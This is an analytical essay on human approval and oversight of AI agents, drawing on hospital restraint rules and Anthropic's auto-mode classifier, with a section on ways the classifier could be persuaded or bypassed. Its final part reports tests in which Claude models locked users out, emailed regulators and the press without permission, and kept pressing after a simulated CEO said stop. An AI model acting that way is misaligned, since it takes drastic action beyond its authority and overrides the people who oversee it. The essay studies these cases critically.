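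The air traffic failure seems like a good case for a swarm. NATS's engineers understood the flight-plan system and the message system that fed it, but finding the fault required knowing how the two connected, which the manufacturer understood better. For a password reset, a swarm would waste several people's time. A company with dozens of agents would have to be especially careful, because each agent could call a meeting of specialists whenever it got stuck.

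### Referral as a suspended state

When software refers a decision up, it needs to stop in a way that lets the work resume. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design in which a control system sits between an agent and its tools. When the system escalates a decision, it saves the agent's state, sends the question to a person or an agent with more authority, and marks the task as pending. The agent resumes only when an answer arrives. The reviewer can accept or reject the action, rewrite it, or let the agent continue with fewer permissions.

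The best point for the agent to stop is just before the action takes effect, since after that the action would have to be undone. At that point Tallam's system stores the exact command, a checkpoint to return to, and a token that stops the same command from running twice. These serve as the agent's handover record. The agent should recheck the facts before it resumes, because the owner may have started using the folder again while the agent waited for an answer.

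Tallam's design also includes a pause with an optional time limit and a deferral with a deadline. Escalation has no time limit or deadline, so an agent that gets no answer could wait forever.

### Asking someone who is busy

The rule that compares the cost of a review with the cost of an error assumes that a reviewer has time to do the review. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) drop that assumption. In their model, several agents share one person, and each agent lacks a piece of information it needs to finish its task. For example, a manager's agents each handle a purchase, and an agent doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. The answer may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it.

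Time is divided into short periods. In each one, an agent can either search the records or do other work on its task. It can also submit a question, which stays pending until the person answers it. The person is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. An agent can keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers all carry penalties, and the aim is to minimize the total.

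Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the records at all. Let *p* be the chance that it is there to begin with, and *α* the chance that one search finds it if so. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)*

If *p* is 0.6 and *α* is 0.5, the chance starts at 30%. It falls to 21% after one failure, 4% after four and 2% after five.

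For an agent with no other work left, the best policy has two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. One tells the agent when to ask. The other tells it when to stop searching while its question is pending. A pending agent should search again, in periods when the person is unavailable, as long as

*q(k) × (cost of an answer + expected cost of waiting) > cost of a search*

Suppose asking a person for an answer carries a penalty of 1, each period of delay adds 1, and the person is available half the time, so the expected wait is two periods. A successful search then avoids a total penalty of 3. If each search carries a penalty of 0.1, searching is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 3.3%, which is the case until five searches have failed.

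When the agent should ask depends on the penalty assigned to interrupting the person. With the same numbers, it should ask immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failures if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Six is one more search than it would make with a question already pending, because the interruption would then have already happened and couldn't be undone.

Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner. In one example, there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and one search will show whether it is. The penalty for an interruption is now 1, and the other penalties stay the same. If the agent has no other work, it should search first, because the average total penalty is 3.1, compared with 3.3 for asking first. If it has one period of other work left, it should ask first, because the average is 3.55,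 compared with 3.60 for searching first. The person can answer while the agent works, whereas a search would take the place of that work. The chance that the person has to answer therefore rises from 50% to 75%.

This example uses only one set of numbers, and the saving is tiny. But when the researchers allowed repeated searches, extra work increased the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined. A company that judges its agents by how rarely they ask a human could therefore penalise good behaviour.

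The model also gives a reason to doubt priority grids. Suppose task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, it is better to answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. A grid that scores each case separately, as Ontario's does, would rank A and B the same way with or without C.

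Wang and colleagues designed a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking. They also tested it on language-model agents doing procurement tasks. When searching had a high cost and the person was available a quarter of the time, the policy's cost was 11% lower than that of a policy that ignored the other agents' questions. When the search cost was still high but the person was always available, its cost was no lower.

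A script played the person in that test, and the agents never made a mistake. The model also assumes that every answer is correct and that an agent never acts on a guess. The agent on the server could easily violate both assumptions, for instance by finding an out-of-date record that names the wrong owner.

### When the reviewers are full

Suppose a company has 40 agents, each agent asks six questions an hour, and each answer takes two minutes. Answering all 240 questions takes 480 minutes every hour, enough to occupy eight reviewers full-time.

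*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) models review as a queue in which questions arrive at random and answers take varying amounts of time. Eight reviewers would not be enough in this model, because they would have no spare time to catch up after a busy spell and the expected wait would grow without limit. A ninth reviewer would bring the average wait down to about 78 seconds, and a tenth to about 25. But if each answer took 15 seconds longer, nine reviewers would have no spare time either.

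The real queue would probably be worse, because agents' questions don't arrive independently. If a shared login system fails, all 40 agents may ask about it in the same minute. Grouping identical questions so that one answer serves every agent would help more than adding another reviewer. Reviewers under pressure can also shorten the queue by reading less carefully, which defeats the purpose of escalating the question to them.

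Besanson argues that a referral is too slow if the expected wait is longer than the time in which the action can still be undone. For an action the agent hasn't taken yet, it seems more useful to compare the wait with the time before delay starts to do harm. For example, a 78-second wait is too long if a disk will fill in a minute, but fine if it won't fill until tomorrow.

### When nobody answers

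An agent needs instructions for silence before it asks. There are four reasonable defaults, which suit different tasks:

| Default | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Tasks with no real deadline | Everyone forgets the question |
| Stop safely | Severe or irreversible actions | Unfinished work does harm |
| Ask the next person | Urgent decisions that several people could make | The next person knows less about the task |
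| Continue with reversible work | Tasks with parts that don't depend on the answer | The agent misjudges which parts those are |

The table doesn't include going ahead with the action because silence isn't consent. Besanson also makes the practical argument that if an unanswered request counts as approved, human oversight disappears exactly when reviewers are busiest. In his example, an agent needs a manager's approval to place an order of €50,000 or more, and the system refuses the order if no decision arrives within 600 seconds. Refusal is a sensible default for most purchases, since someone can place the order later. It would be a poor one when a hospital has its last chance to order a drug before a holiday weekend. In that case, the request should go to another manager well before the ten minutes are up.

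When a repair might affect other services, the Government of Ontario requires the owners of those services to approve it. Owners must either be reachable at all hours or write a policy in advance that an incident manager can apply in their place, and they must also name delegates. The repair can then go ahead without the owner, but a person with authority has still made the decision.

On the shared server, the agent can combine these defaults. While it waits for the engineer, it can clear its own temporary files and measure the free space again. It should ask the administrator if the engineer hasn't acknowledged the question after, say, half an hour, or sooner if the disk is filling quickly. If nobody replies before the task has to end, it should leave the folder where it is and report how much more space is needed.

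Stopping safely can still cause widespread disruption. When the British flight-plan system stopped, the Civil Aviation Authority found no reports of safety incidents as a direct result, but the stoppage disrupted travel for more than 700,000 people. NATS defended the design, arguing that the software couldn't determine whether one flight plan was faulty or many were. In June 2024, however, the company discovered that the original 2018 version would have sent the faulty plan to a person and kept processing the others. That version had a check that could detect the nonsensical result, but the check was missing from the manufacturer's 2021 rewrite. An agent whose question goes unanswered can also stop completely or continue with the rest of its work, but it can continue safely only if it can identify which parts the question affects.

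## Who approves a step, and how long the approval lasts

If the engineer on the shared server replies "yes, go ahead", the agent still needs to know which actions the approval covers and when it expires. American hospitals follow precise rules on both points when they use restraint or seclusion. The federal rule that requires staff to choose the least restrictive measure also specifies who can approve it and for how long.

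### One restraint, hour by hour

The procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations is strictest for violent or self-destructive behaviour that puts someone in immediate physical danger. For example, a man on a psychiatric ward might attack another patient at 10 p.m., when no doctor is in the building.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 p.m. | Trained staff restrain him without waiting for a doctor. |
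| 10:05 p.m. | A nurse phones for an order. It must come from a physician or other licensed practitioner who is responsible for his care and has authority under hospital policy and state law. |
| By 11:00 p.m. | A physician, another licensed practitioner or a specially trained nurse sees him in person. |
| About 2:00 a.m. | The order runs out. If he is still dangerous, a nurse reassesses him and phones for another. |
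| 10:00 p.m. the next day | An authorised practitioner must see and assess him before writing any further order. |

The in-person evaluation covers the man's immediate situation, his reaction to the restraint, his medical and behavioural condition, and whether the restraint should continue. A nurse who does the evaluation must then consult the practitioner responsible for his care as soon as possible. Staff must also consult the attending physician, who has overall charge of his care, if someone else ordered the restraint.

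A single restraint order can last up to four hours for an adult, two hours for a patient aged 9 to 17 and one hour for a younger child. Restraining someone for a full day therefore takes at least six orders for an adult, twelve for a patient aged 9 to 17 and twenty-four for a younger child. States can set stricter limits.

Staff must release the patient as soon as they safely can, even if the order has time left, and the order ends with the release. If the man calms down after twenty minutes but attacks someone again at midnight, staff need a new order, even though the first had two hours left. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which issued the rule, explained in the Federal Register in 2006 that the time limits are check points at which staff must contact the practitioner with new information.

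Staff can act before they have approval only in an emergency, and somebody still has to answer for the decision. CMS lets hospitals write emergency procedures that name who can start a restraint before there is an order, because it did not expect staff to stand by while a patient hurt someone. Staff must get the order while applying the restraint or immediately afterwards. IT departments have a similar exception called break-glass access. Someone who normally can't open a certain record or change a live system can override the lock in an emergency, which usually triggers an alert and a later review.

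### No standing orders

Practitioners may never write an order for restraint or seclusion as a standing order or "as needed". For example, a doctor can't leave a note in the morning that staff may restrain a patient if he turns violent in the evening. The Health Care Financing Administration, which later became CMS, explained in the interim version of the rule, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (1999), that such orders would let a hospital restrain patients indiscriminately. Several people who commented on the rule had seen staff overuse as-needed orders for their own convenience, and thought staff made less effort to calm a patient when they had such an order.

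Most objections were about medication. A sedative at the right moment can help a patient keep control, and some commenters feared that a ban would lead doctors to prescribe sedatives routinely instead of as needed. CMS answered that the ban covers a drug only when staff use it to restrict the patient and it isn't a standard treatment for the condition. It also allowed as-needed restraint for a few patients with rare conditions that make them injure themselves repeatedly, such as Lesch-Nyhan syndrome, provided their treatment plans set the terms.

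The agency changed its mind about written protocols. In 1999 it accepted that a protocol approved by the medical staff could stand in for the order in an emergency, as long as the nurse phoned a practitioner as soon as possible. In 2006 it held in the Federal Register that no protocol can replace an order for each episode, because a protocol may make restraint a normal response to certain behaviour. This seems right. A rule such as "restrain if violent" still requires somebody to decide whether a patient who is shouting and kicking a door counts as violent. Under a standing order, the person who wants to restrain the patient makes that decision.

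### The fight over the one-hour visit

In October 1998 the Hartford Courant reported 142 deaths from restraint or seclusion over ten years. The Health Care Financing Administration issued its interim rule in July 1999. The agency took the time limits from an expert committee at the body that accredits most American hospitals. The rule also required a physician or other independent practitioner to see the patient within an hour. The agency reasoned that a struggling patient is at greater risk of injury, and that someone needs to find out quickly what set off the behaviour.

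The rule drew about 4,200 comments, and almost every physician who wrote in opposed the visit. They said that the episode would often be over by the time a doctor arrived, and that rural hospitals had nobody to send. Hospitals estimated the cost at $62,000 to $750,000 a year. Some commenters predicted that staff would skip seclusion and go straight to restraint so that the doctor only had to come once, or would overmedicate patients to avoid the situation altogether.

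Supporters of the visit had a strong case too. A nurse with a doctorate described patients whom her colleagues had labelled "out of control" when they were physically ill. One man with heart failure became confused from lack of oxygen, and the nurses tied him down and he died. A phone call might not have saved him, because a doctor on the phone learns only what the nurse has noticed. Other commenters thought the visit missed the real problem, since a badly monitored patient could die before the hour was up. They wanted better training and closer monitoring.

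There was little evidence to settle the argument. Pennsylvania's state hospitals required a doctor to examine the patient within half an hour of a verbal order, and their use of restraint had fallen. But the hospitals had made so many other changes at the same time that CMS could not attribute the decline to the examinations. Several organisations sued to block the one-hour requirement and lost in 2000.

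Under a compromise CMS adopted in 2006, someone still had to see the patient within an hour, but it could be a trained registered nurse or physician assistant, who then had to consult the doctor. This kept the main benefit of the visit, having somebody look at the patient, but gave up some independence. One commenter had wanted the attending physician there because that person had taken no part in the events leading up to the restraint. The current text does not prohibit the nurse who started a restraint from also evaluating it.

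The agency acknowledged in the Federal Register that it knew of no research showing that one-hour orders work better than the limits it had chosen. The limits of four, two and one hours are expert judgment, and anyone who borrows them for another field should treat them that way.

### What happens when approval gets harder

Germany went much further in 2018, when its Constitutional Court ruled that a judge must come to the bedside and assess any mechanical restraint lasting more than 30 minutes. *Estimating costs of bedside assessment by a judge* (Hirsch, Flammer and Steinert, 2024) compared 2019 with the average for 2015 to 2017 at all 32 hospitals that admit involuntary psychiatric patients in the state of Baden-Württemberg.

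| Hours per year | 2015–2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical restraint | 201,871 | 93,937 |
| Seclusion | 120,085 | 170,486 |
| Total | 321,956 | 264,423 |

Restraint fell by more than half, but total coercion fell by only 17.9%. Seclusion did not need a judge's approval, and seclusion hours rose by nearly half as much as restraint hours fell. Staff also ended more restraints before a judge had to come, with the share lasting under 30 minutes rising from about 2% to 10.5%. Each decision cost roughly €250 in judges' and doctors' time, or about €43 for every hour of coercion avoided. National guidelines on avoiding coercion came out on the same day as the ruling, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of requiring a judge.

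The shift to seclusion matters for agents because a demanding approval for one action makes the unregulated alternatives more attractive, and these may be nearly as bad. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another path when a user denies a request. An organisation that adds an approval for deleting files should therefore watch what its agents start doing instead.

### Prompts and standing permissions

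Some coding agents, including Copilot CLI and Codex, let users approve a step once or grant a broader permission that lasts for the session or longer. A one-off approval works like a single hospital order, while the broader permission is closer to the as-needed order that hospitals can't use.

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission rule for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. It reports that 5% allow any such command, and another 43% allow whole programming languages such as Python, which has much the same effect in practice. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval prompts switched off.

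A hospital can require an order for every restraint because restraint is supposed to be rare. An agent, by contrast, may need dozens or hundreds of approvals in a day, most of them for harmless commands. If nurses needed an order for every step they took, they would soon find a way to get orders signed in bulk.

Prompts also tell the user little. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports of misused files that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user saw a prompt, but it showed only the command, not its effect on the files. A doctor would be in a similar position if a nurse said which straps she wanted but nothing about the patient.

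### Do people read what they approve?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but reject 39% of the plans it puts to them. The 97% alone doesn't show that users approve carelessly, because a perfectly careful person would approve the same share if 97% of the commands were safe. And a user who rejects a plan may simply want the agent to build something else.

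The company therefore ran an experiment and published it in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Testers refused only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

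The testers caught only six commands that the check missed. Both caught another 137, and both missed 110. Requiring each command to pass the check and then a tester would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to real work. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad command could not harm them. A developer whose own database was at risk would presumably look harder. Each tester also saw only one altered prompt, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had already got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default. Still, developers would have to be more than six times as alert as the testers to match the check, and doing real work seems unlikely to make that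 much difference.

Anthropic's data from real sessions are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Serious harm means harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

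*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about actions. Among those who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

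Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and click through more prompts.

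Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and reading secrets. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, and careful people may be more likely to inspect diffs in the first place. But the result fits the complaint about prompts that hide their effects, since people may pay more attention when they have something concrete to check.

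A record of approvals is also a poor guide to what someone wants. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. Software that uses past approvals to decide which questions it can stop asking may therefore be relying on approvals that people gave out of habit or fatigue.

### An automated check in the person's place

Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for most prompts, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans in August 2026. The company began extending it to most of its other apps in October. Its engineering account from March, when users were approving 93% of prompts, describes three tiers:

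1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written. Broad standing permissions stop working while auto mode is on.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a second AI model, a classifier, which allows or blocks the action before it runs. This covers most shell commands and any change to files outside the project.

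The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on the 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

| | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overstepping actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

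The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40, which makes the system bearable to use, but it also lets through more than twice as many of the actions the check is meant to stop. The measured miss rate is 17%, though with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Anthropic calls the 17% rate a clear improvement for someone who had turned prompts off, and arguably a step back for someone who reads every prompt carefully. Judging by the August experiment, few people read every prompt carefully.

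The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. An agent that has wrongly concluded that an action is justified could persuade the classifier too, for example by arguing that the user approved something similar earlier. Anthropic also withholds the output of the agent's tools, because an attacker could plant instructions there. When the explanations and tool output were included, the classifier was worse at detecting when the agent overstepped. When the user's messages were removed as well, it missed even fewer oversteps, but it blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

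One drawback is that if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. A doctor on the phone similarly has to rely on the nurse's account, so the hospital rule requires someone to go and look at the patient within the hour. The closest equivalent in software is to give the classifier facts that don't come from the agent. Anthropic has started to do this in a small way by giving the classifier the state of the project directly before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code.

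When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. If there is no one to ask, the run ends instead. The classifier is never supposed to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, so the user has to leave auto mode or run them personally.

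Outside groups have also tested the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and changes made in response cut its miss rate on those cases from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack Claude models in auto mode through planted instructions and never succeeded. But only 0.09% of such attempts worked with the check switched off, so that result was mostly due to the models themselves.

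Anthropic still recommends that users review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. People missed 86% of dangerous commands in one experiment, so this advice makes sense only if such a review is different in kind from answering a stream of prompts.

### Does the agent wear down its overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame these problems on the design of the agents rather than on inattentive users. A user must supervise the agent while doing their own work, and the agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. Prompts appear when the agent needs permission, whether or not the user is in a position to judge the request.

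They argue that the damage gets worse over months. They cite what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to step in when it fails. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, then training will favour plans that are easy to skim rather than plans that are right.

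The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and much of the evidence on fading skills comes from other kinds of software. The decline in Anthropic's experiment happened within a session, so it doesn't show what months of use do. But the argument points to a weakness in auto mode. After three blocks in a row, control returns to someone who may not have looked at the screen for an hour, just when the agent is doing something unusual. Keeping all the prompts wouldn't solve this, since the testers with the most practice at answering them did worst.

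Mitchell and colleagues argue against assuming that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent needs authority to act. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, since people rarely read explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more because it comes with one.

Their remedies include having the agent finish a logical unit of work and present it as one batch, requiring explicit verification before a consequential step, and assigning the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approval. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic did essentially this to its testers, and a company could do the same to its staff with harmless fakes. Staff might reasonably dislike it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring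 is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

### A few large approvals that expire

Asking a person for approval less often can be safer, even if some dangerous actions then go unreviewed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, one that refers five actions a day to a reviewer and one that refers five hundred. It finds that the second can have the worse outcome because the reviewer tires. This result comes from a model, not from observing people, but Anthropic's figures show how it could happen.

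Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a day, of which five are dangerous. A person who sees all 500 and catches 5% of the dangerous ones will stop 0.25 of them on average. Now suppose a filter passes on only 20 actions, including four of the dangerous ones, and the person, still fresh, catches 17%. The average rises to 0.68. If *r* is the share of dangerous actions that the filter passes on, fewer prompts are safer whenever

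*r > (catch rate when tired) / (catch rate when fresh)*

With these figures the threshold is 5/17, or about 29%. A filter that missed two-thirds of the dangerous actions would still be better than showing the person everything. But stopping 0.68 out of five is also terrible. Giving people fewer decisions helps only a little unless they also think harder about the ones that remain.

Asking users to approve plans seems better, because plans describe what the agent intends to do in terms users care about, and users evidently do push back on them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends human decisions at defined points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. It also proposes relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. That seems sensible for routine work but is riskier for severe actions,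 because a thousand harmless commands are little evidence of how an agent will handle a rare dangerous one. In a hospital, an order lasts no longer because the ward has an excellent record.

On the shared server, the agent could give the engineer one plan, listing the temporary folders it wants to clear and the logs it wants to compress, and stating that it will leave other people's files alone. The engineer would approve the plan once, and an automated check would then compare each command with it. Moving the old folder, or any other severe step the plan doesn't name, would need a separate decision. This matters because most of the misses Anthropic examined came from reading a general request as consent to something drastic.

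The approval should end when the disk has enough space, or sooner if the facts change, for instance if someone starts using one of the folders. It also needs an outer limit. The hospital's four hours would be a poor choice because an agent can run hundreds of commands in that time. A cap on the number of files or the amount of data the agent can remove would limit the damage better, perhaps with a short time limit as well. Before renewing the approval, the engineer should see what the agent has removed and how much space is left, just as the doctor hears how the patient is doing before extending a restraint.

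An emergency start could work here too. If a runaway process is about to fill the disk, the agent could pause it before getting approval and alert the engineer at the same time. Pausing is easy to undo, so a late approval does little harm. Deleting the process's files would not qualify, because the engineer could no longer save them by refusing approval.

The weakness of approving a whole plan is that users may miss one dangerous line in a plan they otherwise like. Users reject 39% of plans, but that doesn't show they would notice such a line, and a long plan can hide it as easily as a stream of prompts can. Anthropic could test this by repeating its experiment with the dangerous command inside a plan.

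## What an agent may do when it sees wrongdoing and no one has approved action

Suppose an agent preparing a small company's accounts finds a large payment to a supplier that nobody seems to have heard of. Normally it would ask the user. But the user may have invented the supplier, or the only director who could investigate may have approved the payment. If so, escalating the decision would leave it to a suspect. The defaults for an unanswered question don't help much either, because they depend on someone honest eventually reading it.

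People in other jobs face this problem too, and in a few situations the law requires them to act without approval, even against a superior's wishes.

### When an officer must stop a colleague

American courts have held since the 1970s that a police officer who watches a colleague use excessive force can be liable for not stopping it. In Yang v. Hardin (1994), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that the officer is liable only if the officer had reason to know about the excessive force and a realistic opportunity to prevent the harm.

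This duty to intervene became far better known after May 2020, when the Minneapolis officer Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck for about nine minutes. Thomas Lane, an officer only a few days into the job, asked twice whether they should roll Floyd onto his side. Chauvin refused, and none of the three officers with him pulled him off. In 2022 a federal jury convicted all three of failing to give Floyd medical help. It also convicted two of them of failing to intervene, a charge prosecutors did not bring against Lane. Lane's questions did not help Floyd, though they may have helped Lane in court.

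Objecting to a senior colleague is hard, so departments now train officers to do it. Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement, a programme based at Georgetown University's law school, teaches officers what to say and when to step in physically, and has them practise both. Officers who intervene also need protection afterwards. Cariol Horne, a Buffalo officer, says she stopped a colleague who was choking a handcuffed man in 2006. The department fired her in 2008, before she qualified for her full pension, and a court restored it only in 2021. By then Buffalo had passed a law in her name that protects officers who intervene.

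### When a clinician must warn or report

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they let him go because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take the matter further. No one warned Tarasoff, and two months later Poddar killed her.

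The California Supreme Court held in Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976) that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, such as by warning them or calling the police. The majority accepted that therapists would sometimes give unnecessary warnings and thought the lives saved justified them. A dissenting judge objected that therapists can't reliably predict violence, and that patients who fear exposure will withhold information or avoid treatment. In 1985 the state legislature limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

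The duty to report child abuse is broader. In California, teachers, doctors and many others must report a reasonable suspicion. The law gives them immunity for reporting and forbids their supervisors to interfere.

These duties cover only force that happens in front of the officer, a threat against a particular person, or harm to a child. A doctor who learns that a patient is cheating on their taxes generally has to keep that confidential. The law also specifies whom the professional should contact. The person who makes the report is identifiable, can lose their licence, and can be questioned by a lawyer about what they remember.

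An agent usually learns about wrongdoing from documents that somebody else wrote, and it often can't phone or visit a colleague to check. Whistleblower laws protect employees from dismissal, which an agent doesn't need, but they also set out how investigators should treat a report and its source. No similar rules exist for an agent's report.

### Claude Opus 4 and the drug trial

Anthropic disclosed this problem in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how it tested the model before release. Testers gave the model access to a command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and an instruction such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". The model frequently took drastic action, including locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to the media and the police.

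In the published example, the model worked as an information management assistant at a simulated drug company. While handling a simple, largely unrelated question from a simulated user, it found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. Before the user could step in, the model emailed the Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, copying in the news organisation ProPublica. It signed the email "AI Assistant, Clinical Data Analyst" and offered to testify.

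The agent skipped every milder step, such as telling the user, so it never learned whether one would have worked. In its defence, the evidence pointed at the company's leadership, and the email gave a date when they would destroy the original data. A human employee who took the same memo and board minutes to the regulator might well deserve praise. Sending the evidence to a news outlet in the same message is much harder to defend, because the regulator could have acted without publicity.

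The company in the test had also arguably invited the model's behaviour, because the instructions told the model to follow its conscience even where this conflicted with "routine procedures or expectations". That works like a very broad standing permission, written by someone who probably hadn't thought about which actions it covered. Subtler instructions led to similar but somewhat less extreme behaviour.

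Anthropic also ran a classifier over 414 transcripts of automated audits to find surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. It flagged 58 cases for Claude Opus 4 and between 36 and 45 for each of three other Claude models. The classifier counted drastic actions of any kind, so these figures are not rates of whistleblowing. Anthropic saw the emails as part of a general increase in initiative, which also led the model to tidy up a whole piece of code when a user had asked for one change.

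The finding caused a backlash, which VentureBeat covered in *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior*. Anthropic thought this sort of whistleblowing may be right in principle but could go wrong when an agent has incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful with instructions that encourage an agent to take initiative in ethically doubtful settings.

### Later tests

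Researchers have since studied what makes a model more likely to report. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes WhistleBench, which varies how complex the agent's task is, how strongly its instructions appeal to morality, how detailed its workflow is, and which tools it has. WhistleBench counts both contacting someone and writing an unauthorised file as reporting. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) found that telling a model to act morally made it much more likely to contact outsiders, while a more complex task, or a detailed workflow with more tools, made reporting less likely. Rates also differed widely between model families.

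The result about workflows and tools is the most useful for anyone deploying an agent. Models seem to go outside the organisation partly because they have no obvious alternative, and the people who set up the agent can change that.

A 2025 Anthropic test casts more doubt on the models' judgment. Researchers used Petri, the company's automated auditing tool, to give models staged wrongdoing that was plainly harmless, such as a firm dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Models sometimes tried to report these too. They may have been reacting to details like a secret memo and guilty executives, and paying too little attention to whether anyone would get hurt. If so, a model's willingness to report the drug company is poor evidence that it weighed the danger to patients.

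The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported a test in which Claude stayed closer to the human duties. In the scenario, Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised this with the leadership, and a simulated Dario Amodei, the chief executive, reviewed the evidence and told it to stop. Claude kept raising the issue, helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up, and coached her on how to blow the whistle.

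The Bureau presents Claude's coaching of the employee as disobedience, and the lead researcher said it exposed serious gaps in control and accountability. It was still much milder than emailing a regulator, because the employee could check what Claude told her, had legal protections of her own, and made the final decision. But an agent that may not contact a regulator could get around that rule by persuading one person after another to do it, and it would be hard to say exactly when advice became pressure.

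Refusal is the other response that developers measure. According to *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, the model card for Claude Fable 5 shows high refusal rates across Anthropic's models on a mix of tasks that includes surveillance. A model that refuses avoids taking part in the wrongdoing, but the person who asked can still do the task another way.

### What Claude's constitution allows

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. When Claude disagrees with the people it works for, it may raise the concern in the conversation, propose an alternative, ask for more authority, or decline to take part. If someone with the authority to do so has set up a channel for reporting a certain kind of concern, Claude may report such concerns there. Claude may not lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down.

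The next step is contacting an outsider without permission. Askell and colleagues accept that this could be right in principle for severe misconduct, once Claude has exhausted its other options. They nevertheless want Claude to rule it out for now because its judgment isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. They also admit that this departs from what an exemplary human professional would do. People who write rules rarely concede this much to the other side, and doing so makes the rule easier to revise if any of the three reasons stops being true.

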